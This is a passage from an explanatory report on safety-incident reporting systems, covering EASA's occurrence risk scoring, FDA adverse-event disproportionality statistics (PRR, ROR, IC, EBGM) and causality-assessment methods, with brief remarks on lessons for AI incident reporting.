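The analyst gives a point for late recovery because the pilots might have seen the snowplow in time and climbed away without being told. The analyst gives no point for protections because the snowplow was standing where the aircraft would have touched down. The total is 4, which converts to a barrier score of 2. The event is therefore an X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000.

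The same event with a certified four-seat aircraft would be an M2, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000.

A scheme based on actual outcomes would have ranked the snowplow incident near the bottom. If a passenger trips on the boarding stairs and breaks a wrist, and the analyst judges that the fall was unlikely to kill anyone, the severity is E. No barrier stopped the injury, so the score is E0, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000. The snowplow near miss counts ten times as much as the broken wrist, which seems right if the aim is to prevent the next disaster. The alarm prevented a collision, but the same mistake at an airport without one might have killed everyone on board.

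The drawback is that the score depends on a collision the analyst has to imagine, rather than on an injury the analyst can observe, such as a broken wrist. Suppose a second analyst finds that the snowplow was moving and thinks it would probably have left the runway in time. That adds one point for protections, which brings the total to 5 and the barrier score to 3. The event becomes an X3, so its color changes from red to yellow and its value drops from 10,000 to 1,000. Both analysts have followed the rules, and there is no way to check which one was right.

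Because the weights are fixed, analysts don't have to argue over how much each barrier matters, but the regulation includes no evidence for the weights. An AI regulator that wanted a similar score would first need an agreed list of barriers.

### From single events to safety issues

The national authority can change a company's score, and its decision is final. Companies that already used one of two older scoring systems can keep using it, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) includes procedures for converting the scores.

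EASA then searches the repository for what it calls safety issues, with the help of a network of analysts from the member states. It combines the reports with other sources, such as accident investigations, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. According to Poralla, a safety issue has to affect more than one aircraft type, organization or country, and a single occurrence should not necessarily create a new one. The issue should be too broad to solve with a one-off order on a particular aircraft, but narrow enough to fix within a reasonable time. One current example is the poor management of defects that recur after repair.

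EASA ranks these issues and puts the most important into the European Plan for Aviation Safety, along with actions to deal with them. The list needs regular review. EASA tightened its criteria in 2025 and has been checking older issues against them, including the ground handling issues, most of which date from before 2021. It removes or rewrites the ones that no longer qualify.

### Gaps in the data

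The repository collected about 690,000 records in 2023 and 2024, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025). That is roughly 345,000 a year, more than three times the number of reports NASA received in 2023. Aircraft operators filed almost twice as many reports in 2024 as in 2019, and airports more than twice as many. Air traffic had only recently recovered from the pandemic, so most of this growth probably comes from more reporting rather than more flights. Like NASA, EASA treats the number of reports as an indicator of safety culture.

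Reports from air navigation providers, which employ the controllers, instead fell in both 2023 and 2024, to 4% below the 2019 level. The count alone can't show whether flying became safer or controllers became less willing to report.

The risk scores are less complete. They have been compulsory since January 2023, but 41% of the records from the next two years had no score. Another 13% were marked "pending", an option that EASA created for new reports with little information. One member state, which EASA does not name, accounted for 83,512 of the 87,391 pending records.

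Only 28% of records had both a score and a key risk area. This is partly due to a flaw in the regulation, which doesn't require anyone to record the key risk area, even though an analyst who applies the scheme directly has to choose one to work out the severity. Until 2021, 13% to 20% of each year's records also didn't identify the type of organization that had reported, but that share has since fallen below 10%.

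The scores that exist are not always consistent. About one in five of the accidents and serious incidents with a score were scored green, which EASA does not expect for such events. Authorities also gave yellow scores to more than 1,500 events that they had classed as having no effect on safety. Some problems start before reports reach an authority. In 2024, EASA complained of poor-quality reports with little value and of organizations processing reports that others had already processed.

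Mistakes in scoring the most serious cases matter far more than other scoring mistakes because the values span such a wide range. The repository's two years of data include about 30,600 records scored X7, worth 0.1 each, or about 3,060 in total. The two analysts who disagreed over the snowplow differed by 9,000 on a single event. A regulator that adds up such scores should therefore have a second person check every red score.

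EASA has inspected national authorities' compliance with the reporting regulation since 2018 and recently added the risk scheme to these inspections. In 2024 it made 574 findings of non-compliance across all the aviation rules it inspects, 212 of which would raise safety concerns if the authority did not correct them in time. EASA acknowledges that 2023 was the risk scheme's first compulsory year and that completion improved in 2024. EASA's next annual review, *ASR 2026* (2026), came out in October 2026 and covers 2025.

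It is harder to establish whether the system prevents accidents. The European Commission tried to do so in its 2021 evaluation and reported that the collection and analysis of reports had improved, though with some deficiencies. But the evaluation covered 2015 to 2019, before the risk scores became compulsory, so it can't show whether they help. EASA now uses the scores to compare types of accident within each area of aviation. More than 70% of records lack the score, the key risk area or both, so a type of accident could rank low only because the countries where it is most common leave those fields blank.

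## FDA drug reports: finding a signal by statistics

The European risk scheme scores one event at a time, which works because an analyst can usually see how a snowplow on a runway might have led to a disaster. Drug reports are harder to judge one by one. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a new drug might have had it anyway, and the report rarely shows whether the drug caused it. The FDA therefore also compares reports with each other. If heart attacks make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, its reviewers have a reason to look closer. They use a statistical test called disproportionality analysis to check whether people report an event with one product more often than expected from the rest of the database.

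### From the patient to the database

A drug report usually starts with a patient, a relative or a health professional who suspects a side effect. They can write to the FDA or to the manufacturer. According to the FDA's best practices for its safety staff (FDA, 2024), manufacturers must pass on to the agency certain events that the public reports to them.

The FDA stores the reports in FAERS, whose data moved into the new AEMS in March 2026. Coders translate the reporter's words into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that a computer can count similar events together. They might file a patient's report that her kidneys "packed up" under "acute kidney injury". MedDRA has a separate term for "subacute kidney injury", so an analyst who counts only one of the terms will miss the reports filed under the other.

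Duplicates are a particular problem in FAERS. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) write in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that some cases have so many copies that they can create a false signal or hide a real one. Software can look for duplicates with fixed rules or by estimating the probability that two records describe the same patient. Neither method is standard, and both usually miss some duplicates, so Cutroneo and colleagues advise analysts to also check individual cases by eye.

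The quality of the narratives also varies widely. The most useful ones say how long after the first dose the reaction began, and give the test results, the treatment and the outcome. If these details are missing, FDA reviewers can ask the reporter or the company for more information, much as NASA's analysts do in callbacks, and may request laboratory results or an autopsy report.

### What the reviewers read

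NASA's analysts read every report at least once, but the FDA divides its attention according to risk. For the first three years after it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, reviewers generally go through all new reports every week. After that, they look each week only at reports of events they already have a reason to watch, and they run a statistical screen of all the drug's reports at least once a year. An unexpected reaction to an old drug may go unnoticed until the next screen, unless a doctor publishes the case or another regulator raises it first.

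In 2007, Congress required the FDA to write a summary analysis of each drug's reports 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. The FDA reviewed these summaries and concluded that they largely repeated its existing work. Many drugs for rare diseases also never reached 10,000 users. Congress dropped the requirement in 2016.

The statistical screen only suggests what to investigate. National Academies slides on the FDA's process describe it as a supplement to clinical experts' review of cases. Reviewers may set a lower threshold for serious events or for drugs they know little about, and may investigate if a statistic doubles over some period. They also know that a drug can cause a reaction without producing an unusual statistic.

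When reviewers consider a signal important, they build a case series, a set of similar reports to study together. They first write a case definition, the combination of signs, symptoms and test results that a report must match. They then search FAERS and the medical literature, judge whether the drug plausibly caused the event in each matching report, and look for patterns across the cases that remain, such as a similar delay between the first dose and the event.

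Reviewers can also divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions pharmacies dispensed. This gives some sense of scale, but it isn't the incidence of the side effect, because many cases go unreported and the prescription figures are national estimates.

### The quarterly list

The 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential signals it finds at least partly through these reports. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug means only that the agency is evaluating the signal. The evaluation can end with no action, a change to the label, a demand for more data, special restrictions on use, or withdrawal of the drug.

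The FDA's *January - March 2026* list has 20 entries, ranging from severe skin reactions to discolored semen. By June 4, 2026, the FDA had closed two without action and was still evaluating the other 18.

Of the 20 entries on the FDA's *July - September 2023* list, 16 had a new warning or other label change for at least one of the drugs by March 2026, two had closed without action, and two were still open. This record is impressive, but reviewers screened the entries before listing them, so it is weak evidence that the statistics alone are accurate.

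Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy, appears on the 2023 list three times. The FDA was evaluating whether it and other GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, could cause hair loss, suicidal thoughts, or aspiration (inhaling material from the stomach). The agency published the list on January 2, 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA probes hair loss, other potential weight loss drug side effects*. HealthDay's *New Side Effects Reported for GLP-1 RA Weight-Loss Drugs* lists at least 422 reports of hair loss, 201 of suicide or suicidal thoughts, and 18 that mentioned aspiration for semaglutide and a similar drug, tirzepatide, through September 2023.

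Aspiration had by far the fewest reports but led to the first label changes. GLP-1 drugs slow the emptying of the stomach, so a patient who has fasted before surgery may still have food in it. In October and November 2024, the manufacturers added a warning about aspiration during general anesthesia or deep sedation. The FDA required a trial to test whether pausing the drug and changing the length of the fast would help.

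The Ozempic and Rybelsus labels listed hair loss as a side effect by May 2025, while the FDA judged Wegovy's label already adequate. The agency did not answer the question about suicidal thoughts until January 2026, and it needed trials and health records to do so.

### The two-by-two table

Disproportionality analysis starts by sorting every report in the database into one of four cells. For example, an analyst with an invented database of 100,000 reports wants to know whether drug X might cause liver failure.

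| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 8 | b = 192 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 400 | d = 99,400 | 99,800 |
| Total | 408 | 99,592 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 408 of the 100,000 reports, or 0.408%. If drug X were typical, 0.408% of its 200 reports would also be about liver failure. The expected count is therefore:

expected = (a + b) × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + c + d) = 200 × 408 ÷ 100,000 = 0.816

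The database contains eight such reports, nearly ten times as many. The four common measures express this excess in slightly different ways.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides liver failure's share of the reports on drug X by its share of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 4% ÷ 0.401% ≈ 10

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It compares the number of liver failure reports with the number of other reports, first for drug X and then for the other drugs:

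ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (8 ÷ 192) ÷ (400 ÷ 99,400) ≈ 10.4

The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, usually with a correction for small numbers. An IC of 0 means the counts match, 1 means twice as many reports as expected, and 2 means four times as many. The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), which the FDA has long used, also compares observed with expected counts, but uses the rest of the database to correct for small numbers.

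| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal | Result for drug X |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR of at least 2, chi-squared of at least 4, and at least 3 reports | PRR 10, chi-squared 55, 8 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% confidence limit above 1, and at least 3 reports | ROR 10.4, lower limit 5.1, 8 reports |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | IC 2.7, lower limit about 1.5 |
| EBGM | Lower limit of the 90% interval (EB05) of at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

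Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table are from what chance would produce. Drug X easily passes the first three tests.

None of these formulas includes the number of people who took drug X. The drug's other reports in effect serve as a substitute denominator. Wider use of drug X raises a and b by the same proportion, so its effect cancels out when the analyst divides one by the other. Under-reporting also cancels out if people report the same share of liver failures as of other events.

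With this substitute, the method can find an unusual pattern of harm but can't show that a drug increases every kind of harm. If a drug doubled the rate of every kind, both a and b would double and the ROR would stay the same.

Statisticians have argued over whether the ROR can do more than the PRR. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) treats the database as a case-control study, a design that compares people who had an event with people who did not. On this view, the ROR can estimate the relative risk of taking a drug if the analyst chooses the comparison reports carefully. Cutroneo and colleagues disagree, citing studies that compared disproportionality results with relative risks from trials and other research. Those studies found only weak to moderate correlations, even for the kinds of reaction best suited to the comparison. The later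 evidence supports their caution. The choice hardly matters for screening, because the two ratios are nearly identical when the event is rare.

### Why one report can look like a strong signal

Suppose another drug in the same database has only ten reports, and one of them is about liver failure. The expected count is 10 × 0.408%, or 0.0408. One report is about 25 times the expected count, so this drug looks more suspicious than drug X, which has eight reports.

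The drug passes the other two tests, with a chi-squared of about 5.2 and a lower confidence limit of about 3.4 for its ROR. Only the rule requiring at least three reports prevents a signal. A large database covers thousands of drugs and thousands of events, so many drug-event pairs will have a single report caused by coincidence or a coding mistake, and a tiny expected count that makes that report look striking.

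Shrinkage deals with this by pulling a ratio toward 1 when there is little evidence behind it. A common version of the IC adds half a report to both counts:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The table shows this for drug X, the drug with ten reports, and a third drug with 1,000 reports, 100 of them about liver failure.

| Drug | Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC | Lower limit of IC |
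|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 8 | 0.816 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Drug with 10 reports | 1 | 0.0408 | 24.5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| Drug with 1,000 reports | 100 | 4.08 | 24.5 | 21.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

The second and third drugs have the same raw ratio, 24.5. Adding half a report barely changes the third drug's ratio, because its observed count is 100 and its expected count is 4.08. The second drug's ratio falls to 2.8, because half a report is twelve times its expected count of 0.0408. Its lower limit of −2.3 means that the data would also fit a true reporting ratio of about one-fifth, so the analyst can learn almost nothing from the single report. Drug X now ranks above the second drug, as it should. Without the extra half report, the IC would be 3.3 for drug X and 4.6 for the second drug.

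The EBGM estimates its correction from the whole database instead of using a fixed one. Its algorithm, the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker, first estimates how the ratios of observed to expected reports vary across all pairs of drugs and events. It then combines this overall pattern with the count for each pair. A pair with one report ends up close to the overall pattern, while a pair with hundreds stays close to its own raw ratio. The four cells alone are therefore not enough to calculate the EBGM for drug X.

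A real side effect also starts with one or two reports, and shrinkage will hide it until more arrive, so reviewers still need to read individual cases. The FDA accepts that a single well-documented report can strongly suggest a causal link if the event is rare and usually caused by drugs, or if it came back when the patient took the drug again. An agency with a few dozen AI incident reports would have no more than one or two reports for almost every combination of model and harm.

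### How well the methods find real side effects

In an early test, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied the PRR to the Yellow Card database, the UK's collection of suspected drug reactions. They chose the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and looked for pairs with at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. For 1996 to 1998, they found 481 signals:

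| Result of evaluation | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Known side effect | 70% | 337 |
| Probably due to the patient's disease | 13% | 63 |
| Needed further evaluation | 17% | 82 |

The 70% is reassuring because the method found hundreds of side effects that doctors already knew were real, but it also means that most signals gave the regulator no new information. The remaining 82 average between five and six per drug, which a small team could investigate. The published summary doesn't give how many of those 82 turned out to be real, or how many real side effects the method missed.

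Those two gaps correspond to the usual measures of performance: sensitivity, the share of real side effects that a method finds, and precision, the share of its signals that are real. The European project PROTECT, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) ran with drug companies and other partners from 2009 to 2015, compared methods in more detail. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* (Kurz, 2017) summarizes its results. An agency can choose among the PRR, ROR and similar statistics mainly for ease of use. The choice of threshold needs more thought, because a lower threshold finds problems earlier but gives staff more signals to check.

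PROTECT also found that calculating the statistic separately for groups of patients, such as children and the elderly, works better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. A reaction that occurs mainly in children can be missed when most of the reports in the database are about adults.

The EMA applied these findings in 2016. In its monthly or twice-monthly reports on more than 1,500 drugs, it changed the statistic and thresholds, added figures by age group, and marked the side effects already on the label. Kurz, who works for the agency, writes that early results showed fewer false positives and more signals that held up on review.

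Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) are less enthusiastic about separate analyses of patient groups in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Smaller groups have smaller counts, which produce more chance signals, and a difference between men and women may reflect who visits a doctor or who receives the drug. Both views can be right, because looking at subgroups may help an agency that can check each extra signal but may mislead people if a researcher publishes the signals unchecked.

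Hammad and colleagues also describe a comparison of 15 signal detection algorithms, covering 220 products in seven databases held by national regulators, international bodies and drug companies. No algorithm was best everywhere, and higher sensitivity often came with lower precision. Precision also fell the longer a drug had been on the market, partly because a wider range of patients had started to take it and unrelated reports had accumulated. A threshold that works in a drug's first year may therefore produce too many false signals in its tenth year.

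The main reason to use these statistics is speed. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* reports that disproportionality methods can detect signals years earlier than traditional manual review. The methods are most useful for rare events that are often caused by drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. They are much less useful for heart attacks and cancer, which are common among people who take no drugs.

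### Publicity, masking and disease

The ratio is reliable only if people report different events with similar diligence, and publicity can quickly make reporting uneven. Suppose a news story links drug X to liver failure and prompts eight more reports of old cases. The PRR rises from about 10 to about 19, although the drug is no more dangerous than before.

Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market, reports of severe muscle breakdown increased for other drugs in its class, the statins. Cutroneo and colleagues say recent studies have found publicity to be less of a problem for signal detection than experts once feared. An analyst can check for an effect of publicity by recalculating the ratio for each period and seeing whether it jumped after a warning or news story.

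Masking has the opposite effect and hides a real signal. Suppose a new product enters the invented database with 5,000 reports, 4,000 of them about liver failure. Liver failure's share of the reports on drugs other than X rises from 0.4% to 4.2%. Drug X still has eight liver failure cases among its 200 reports, but its PRR falls from 10 to about 0.95, so it no longer looks unusual. An analyst can recover the signal by removing the new product's reports and repeating the calculation.

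Many reports of one side effect can also mask another side effect of the same drug. If users of drug X filed another 1,800 reports about nausea, the eight liver failures would be 0.4% of its reports instead of 4%, and the PRR would be about 1, even though the number of liver failures hadn't changed. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that a drug is safe, let alone that it protects against the event.

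Confounding by disease arises when the condition a drug treats can itself cause the reported event. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so pancreatitis will stand out among the reports for many diabetes drugs even if none of them causes it. The usual remedy is to compare a drug only with others for the same disease. For example, an early analysis of FDA reports suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, cause acute kidney injury. According to Hammad and colleagues, the signal disappeared when researchers used a more suitable comparison group, and later studies suggested that the drugs may even protect the kidneys.

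Comparing a drug only with similar drugs can also hide a real signal. Many cancer drugs damage the heart, so a new one that does the same may look normal beside them. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a second check.

A drug can also show a signal that comes from another drug patients often take with it. ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, may appear to cause low blood sugar because many people who take them also take drugs for diabetes.

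The ratio can't be turned into an incidence rate, even with a perfect comparison, because the number of users and the share of cases reported are unknown. A PRR of 10 therefore doesn't mean that drug X makes liver failure ten times as likely. It also doesn't show that drug X is riskier than a drug with a PRR of 5, since the second drug's PRR may be lower only because it has more reports of other problems.

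### Too many weak studies

Anyone can download the coded fields of the FDA's reports and calculate these ratios, and many researchers have published the results. They may find a real safety problem this way without waiting for a regulator or manufacturer to act. But Cutroneo and colleagues find that many of the papers treat a high ratio as proof that a drug causes harm, or use it to rank drugs by safety. Regulators never notice most of these papers, and later research doesn't confirm their findings.

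Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 such studies. In 78, the researchers did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and in 32 they gave no threshold for a signal. Researchers who leave these choices open can try several definitions and publish the one that produces a striking result.

A false signal can take years of work to refute. An early analysis found an unusual number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, among people who took statins. An FDA investigation and larger studies by other researchers found no increased risk. Meanwhile, a patient who read about the signal might have given up a drug that prevents heart attacks.

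READUS-PV, a 2024 guideline, is meant to improve the published studies. Experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a checklist of what a paper should disclose, including how the researchers defined cases, chose the comparison group and dealt with bias. The guideline also advises researchers to consider their findings alongside other evidence.

Hammad and colleagues welcome the checklist but doubt it will solve the problem, because a well-described analysis of biased reports is still biased. They note that nobody has tested whether the guideline reduces false signals, though they concede that this is normal for a new reporting guideline. They also object to calling disproportionality analysis a "study design", because they think the term suggests controls that the method doesn't have. They want journals to reject papers that rely on these statistics alone, and they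 want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which signals should be made public.

All four critics work for the drug company Takeda, which benefits when fewer people publish alarming claims about its products. Their statistical criticism is still sound, and it largely matches that of Cutroneo and colleagues, who work mostly at universities and hospitals. The proposal to limit what becomes public is harder to defend, because the FDA publishes unconfirmed signals every quarter and explains clearly what they mean.

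Asking journals to require a review of the individual cases seems more reasonable, but outside researchers would need the case narratives for that. The FDA leaves these out of its public data to protect patients' privacy, and researchers may have to file freedom of information requests to get them. If journals became stricter without narratives becoming easier to get, signal detection would be left mostly to regulators and manufacturers.

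### Testing a signal against health records

The FDA can test a signal in Sentinel, a distributed network of health care databases held by partner organizations. The data include insurance claims and electronic health records. Unlike FAERS reports, these records show how many people took a drug and include events that nobody thought to report.

To test a signal, analysts compare people who have just started the drug with people who have just started a different drug for the same disease. They adjust for differences between the groups, such as age and earlier illnesses, and look at how often the event occurs in each. This gives them an estimate of risk, which they can't get from a count of reports.

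The FDA did this for GLP-1 drugs and suicide. It had begun to investigate in July 2023, after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior. An initial review of the clinical trials found no link, but each trial had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. FDA (2026) describes the two larger analyses that followed:

| | Combined clinical trials | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| People taking a GLP-1 drug | 60,338 | 1,161,983 |
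| Comparison group | 47,572 taking a placebo | 1,081,155 starting an SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Event | Suicidal thoughts or behavior | Intentional self-harm |
| Result | No increased risk | No increased risk |

The two analyses make up for each other's weaknesses. The 91 trials assigned patients to a drug or placebo, which largely removes confounding by disease, but together they included far fewer people than the Sentinel study. Sentinel was large enough to pick up rarer events, but it relied on insurance claims, which are a poor record of thoughts patients don't mention to a doctor. It also included only people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA found no increased risk among those who also had obesity, but the study did not cover people who take the drugs only to lose weight.

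Researchers also hope to use health records to find new signals, not only to test existing ones. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, 2022) describes growing interest in this approach as a potentially faster form of surveillance. PROTECT also found the approach promising, but warned that a database may not cover the right drugs and diagnoses, and that experts would still have to review the results.

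On January 13, 2026, the FDA asked the manufacturers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from their labels. The labels had carried the warning since the FDA approved the drugs for weight loss, because of experience with older weight-loss medicines. Two months later, the FDA's quarterly list still described the signal as under evaluation.

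## Judging whether a drug caused the event in one report

When FDA reviewers read the individual reports behind a high reporting ratio, they have to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the event in each one. Specialists call this causality assessment and have disagreed about how to do it since at least the 1970s.

### The evidence an assessor looks for

An assessor usually starts with timing. A rash that appeared before the first dose has some other cause, while one that appeared a week later might come from the drug. The assessor also considers whether the drug's known effects on the body could explain the event, and whether doctors have reported the same reaction before. If the reaction gets worse at higher doses or eases at lower ones, the drug is more likely to be the cause.

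Other possible causes are harder to rule out. The patient was usually ill already and may have been taking several drugs, and the report may not mention the tests that would exclude another explanation.

Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the patient improves. Improvement suggests that the drug caused the event, but many illnesses pass on their own, and doctors often treat the reaction at the same time. Dechallenge is no help if the patient dies or if the drug was a single injection, such as a vaccine.

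Rechallenge means giving the patient the drug again. If the same event returns, coincidence is a much less likely explanation. But a doctor will not want to repeat a drug after seeing the patient's liver fail. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 FDA cases from 2024, or 0.4%. Replaying an AI incident would be much safer than giving a patient the drug again.

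### Expert judgment: the WHO-UMC categories

*Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites a review that identified 34 methods of causality assessment and sorted them into expert judgment, algorithms with fixed questions, and Bayesian methods, which calculate a probability.

The most familiar system of expert judgment comes from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), the Swedish body that maintains WHO's global database of drug reports. An assessor reads the whole report and chooses one of six categories:

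| Category | Broad meaning |
|---|---|
| Certain | Strong evidence on every point, usually including a positive rechallenge |
| Probable | The timing fits, the patient improved off the drug, and another cause is unlikely |
| Possible | The timing fits, but another cause could explain the event or information is missing |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong, or another cause is more plausible |
| Conditional | A temporary category while the assessor seeks more information |
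| Unassessable | The report is too incomplete or contradictory to judge |

The guidance for choosing among them is deliberately loose, so two assessors can weigh the same report differently without either breaking a rule.

### Ten questions: the Naranjo scale

The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, replaces the overall judgment with ten questions. Each answer has a fixed score, and the total ranges from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

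Suppose one of the eight liver failure reports on drug X describes a 52-year-old man who started the drug on March 1. On March 25 his skin turned yellow, and blood tests showed that his liver was failing. His doctors stopped the drug, and he recovered over the next six weeks. He took no other medicines and didn't drink. Tests for viral hepatitis and the other usual causes were negative. Nobody gave him the drug again.

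The points below follow the instructions in LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury caused by drugs.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Answer for this patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No, the drug is new | 0 |
| 2. Did the event begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Yes, 24 days after | 2 |
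| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Don't know, he never restarted | 0 |
| 5. Could another cause explain it on its own? | −1 | +2 | 0 | No, the tests were negative | 2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Don't know, he had no placebo | 0 |
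| 7. Was there a toxic level of the drug in the blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Don't know, nobody measured it | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Don't know, the dose never changed | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, blood tests | 1 |
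| Total | | | | | 6 |

With 6 points, drug X is a "probable" cause. An assessor using the WHO-UMC categories would most likely choose "probable" too. The man's case scores 0 on question 1 even though the FDA holds seven similar reports. A yes requires at least two detailed published reports or a listing in a reliable source such as the drug's label. A new side effect therefore scores one point lower on this question than a known one.

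The next table changes one fact at a time.

| Change to the report | WHO-UMC category | Naranjo score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probable | 6, probable |
| The reporter left out the hepatitis tests | Possible, or conditional while someone asks for the results | 4, possible |
| The man tested positive for hepatitis | Possible or unlikely | 3, possible |
| He restarted the drug by mistake and his liver failed again | Certain | 8, probable |

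Leaving out one set of test results moves the case from probable to possible under both methods. On the Naranjo scale, finding hepatitis, which could explain the whole illness, lowers the score by only one point compared with never testing for it. A positive rechallenge, the best evidence an assessor is likely to get, still leaves the case one point short of the 9 needed for definite. An assessor could reach 9 by also counting the first episode as an earlier reaction under question 9, but that would count the same fact twice.

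Most real reports contain less information than this one. In Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, four assessors applied the scale to 723 FDA cases. Treatment dates were missing so often that the assessors gave no points for timing in 99% of cases, and they gave none for questions 7, 8 and 9 in any case. Nearly all the useful variation in scores came from the questions on other causes and objective evidence. The assessors worked from the public coded fields. FDA reviewers can also read the narratives, so they should be able to answer more of the questions.

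### Bayesian methods

With a Bayesian method, the assessor calculates a probability instead of choosing a category. The starting point is the odds that the drug, rather than something else, would cause such an event in such a patient. Each fact in the report then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely that fact is if the drug was the cause than if it wasn't:

final odds = starting odds × ratio for timing × ratio for recovery × ratio for tests

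For the man on drug X, suppose the starting odds that the drug caused the event are even, the timing and the recovery are each twice as likely if it did, and the negative tests are five times as likely. The final odds are 1 × 2 × 2 × 5, or 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. Without the tests, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

This approach handles missing facts well, and anyone can see and challenge its assumptions, but somebody has to supply the numbers. If the starting odds are 1 to 10 instead of even, the final odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%, and for a new drug nobody knows which starting odds are right. The multiplication also assumes that the facts are independent of each other given the cause. Assessors more often use the WHO-UMC categories and the Naranjo scale, perhaps because good numbers are hard to find.

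### How often assessors agree

Researchers can't easily check whether an assessment is correct, because nobody knows for certain what caused most of the events. They usually test whether different assessors reach the same answer, and measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each rate 80% of cases possible and 20% probable. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions* labels 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

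Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, had two physicians and four pharmacists judge the same cases without the Naranjo scale and later with it. They reported much greater agreement with the scale. But Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which the scale produced no more agreement than expert judgment did. Naranjo's team had used published case reports, which are often more complete than everyday records.

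The Liverpool tool, which turns a revised set of Naranjo's questions into a flowchart, has a similar history. Its developers found moderate agreement between raters on published cases (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011, *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool*). Mouton and colleagues then tried it on records from South African hospitals. For each case, they randomly assigned two of their four raters to the tool and the other two to the WHO-UMC categories. The raters agreed much more often when they used the categories, perhaps partly because they were familiar with expert judgment and new to the flowchart.

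Experts don't always agree well either. In *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues, 2007), five senior experts estimated the probability that a drug was the cause, and their agreement was barely better than chance. The researchers sorted the estimates into seven levels, which leaves more room to disagree than four categories do, but that can hardly explain all of the disagreement. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), four judges tried ten algorithms on cases from a Brazilian hospital, and none of the algorithms gave fully reproducible results.

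| Study | Assessors and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naranjo and colleagues | 6 assessors, 63 cases | Judgment without the scale | 0.21–0.40 |
| Naranjo and colleagues | Same | Naranjo scale | 0.69–0.86 |
| Arimone and colleagues | 5 assessors, 31 drug-event pairs | Estimated probability | 0.05 |
| Gallagher and colleagues | 7 assessors, 37 cases | Liverpool tool | 0.43 |
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 assessors, 48 drug-event pairs | WHO-UMC categories | 0.61 |
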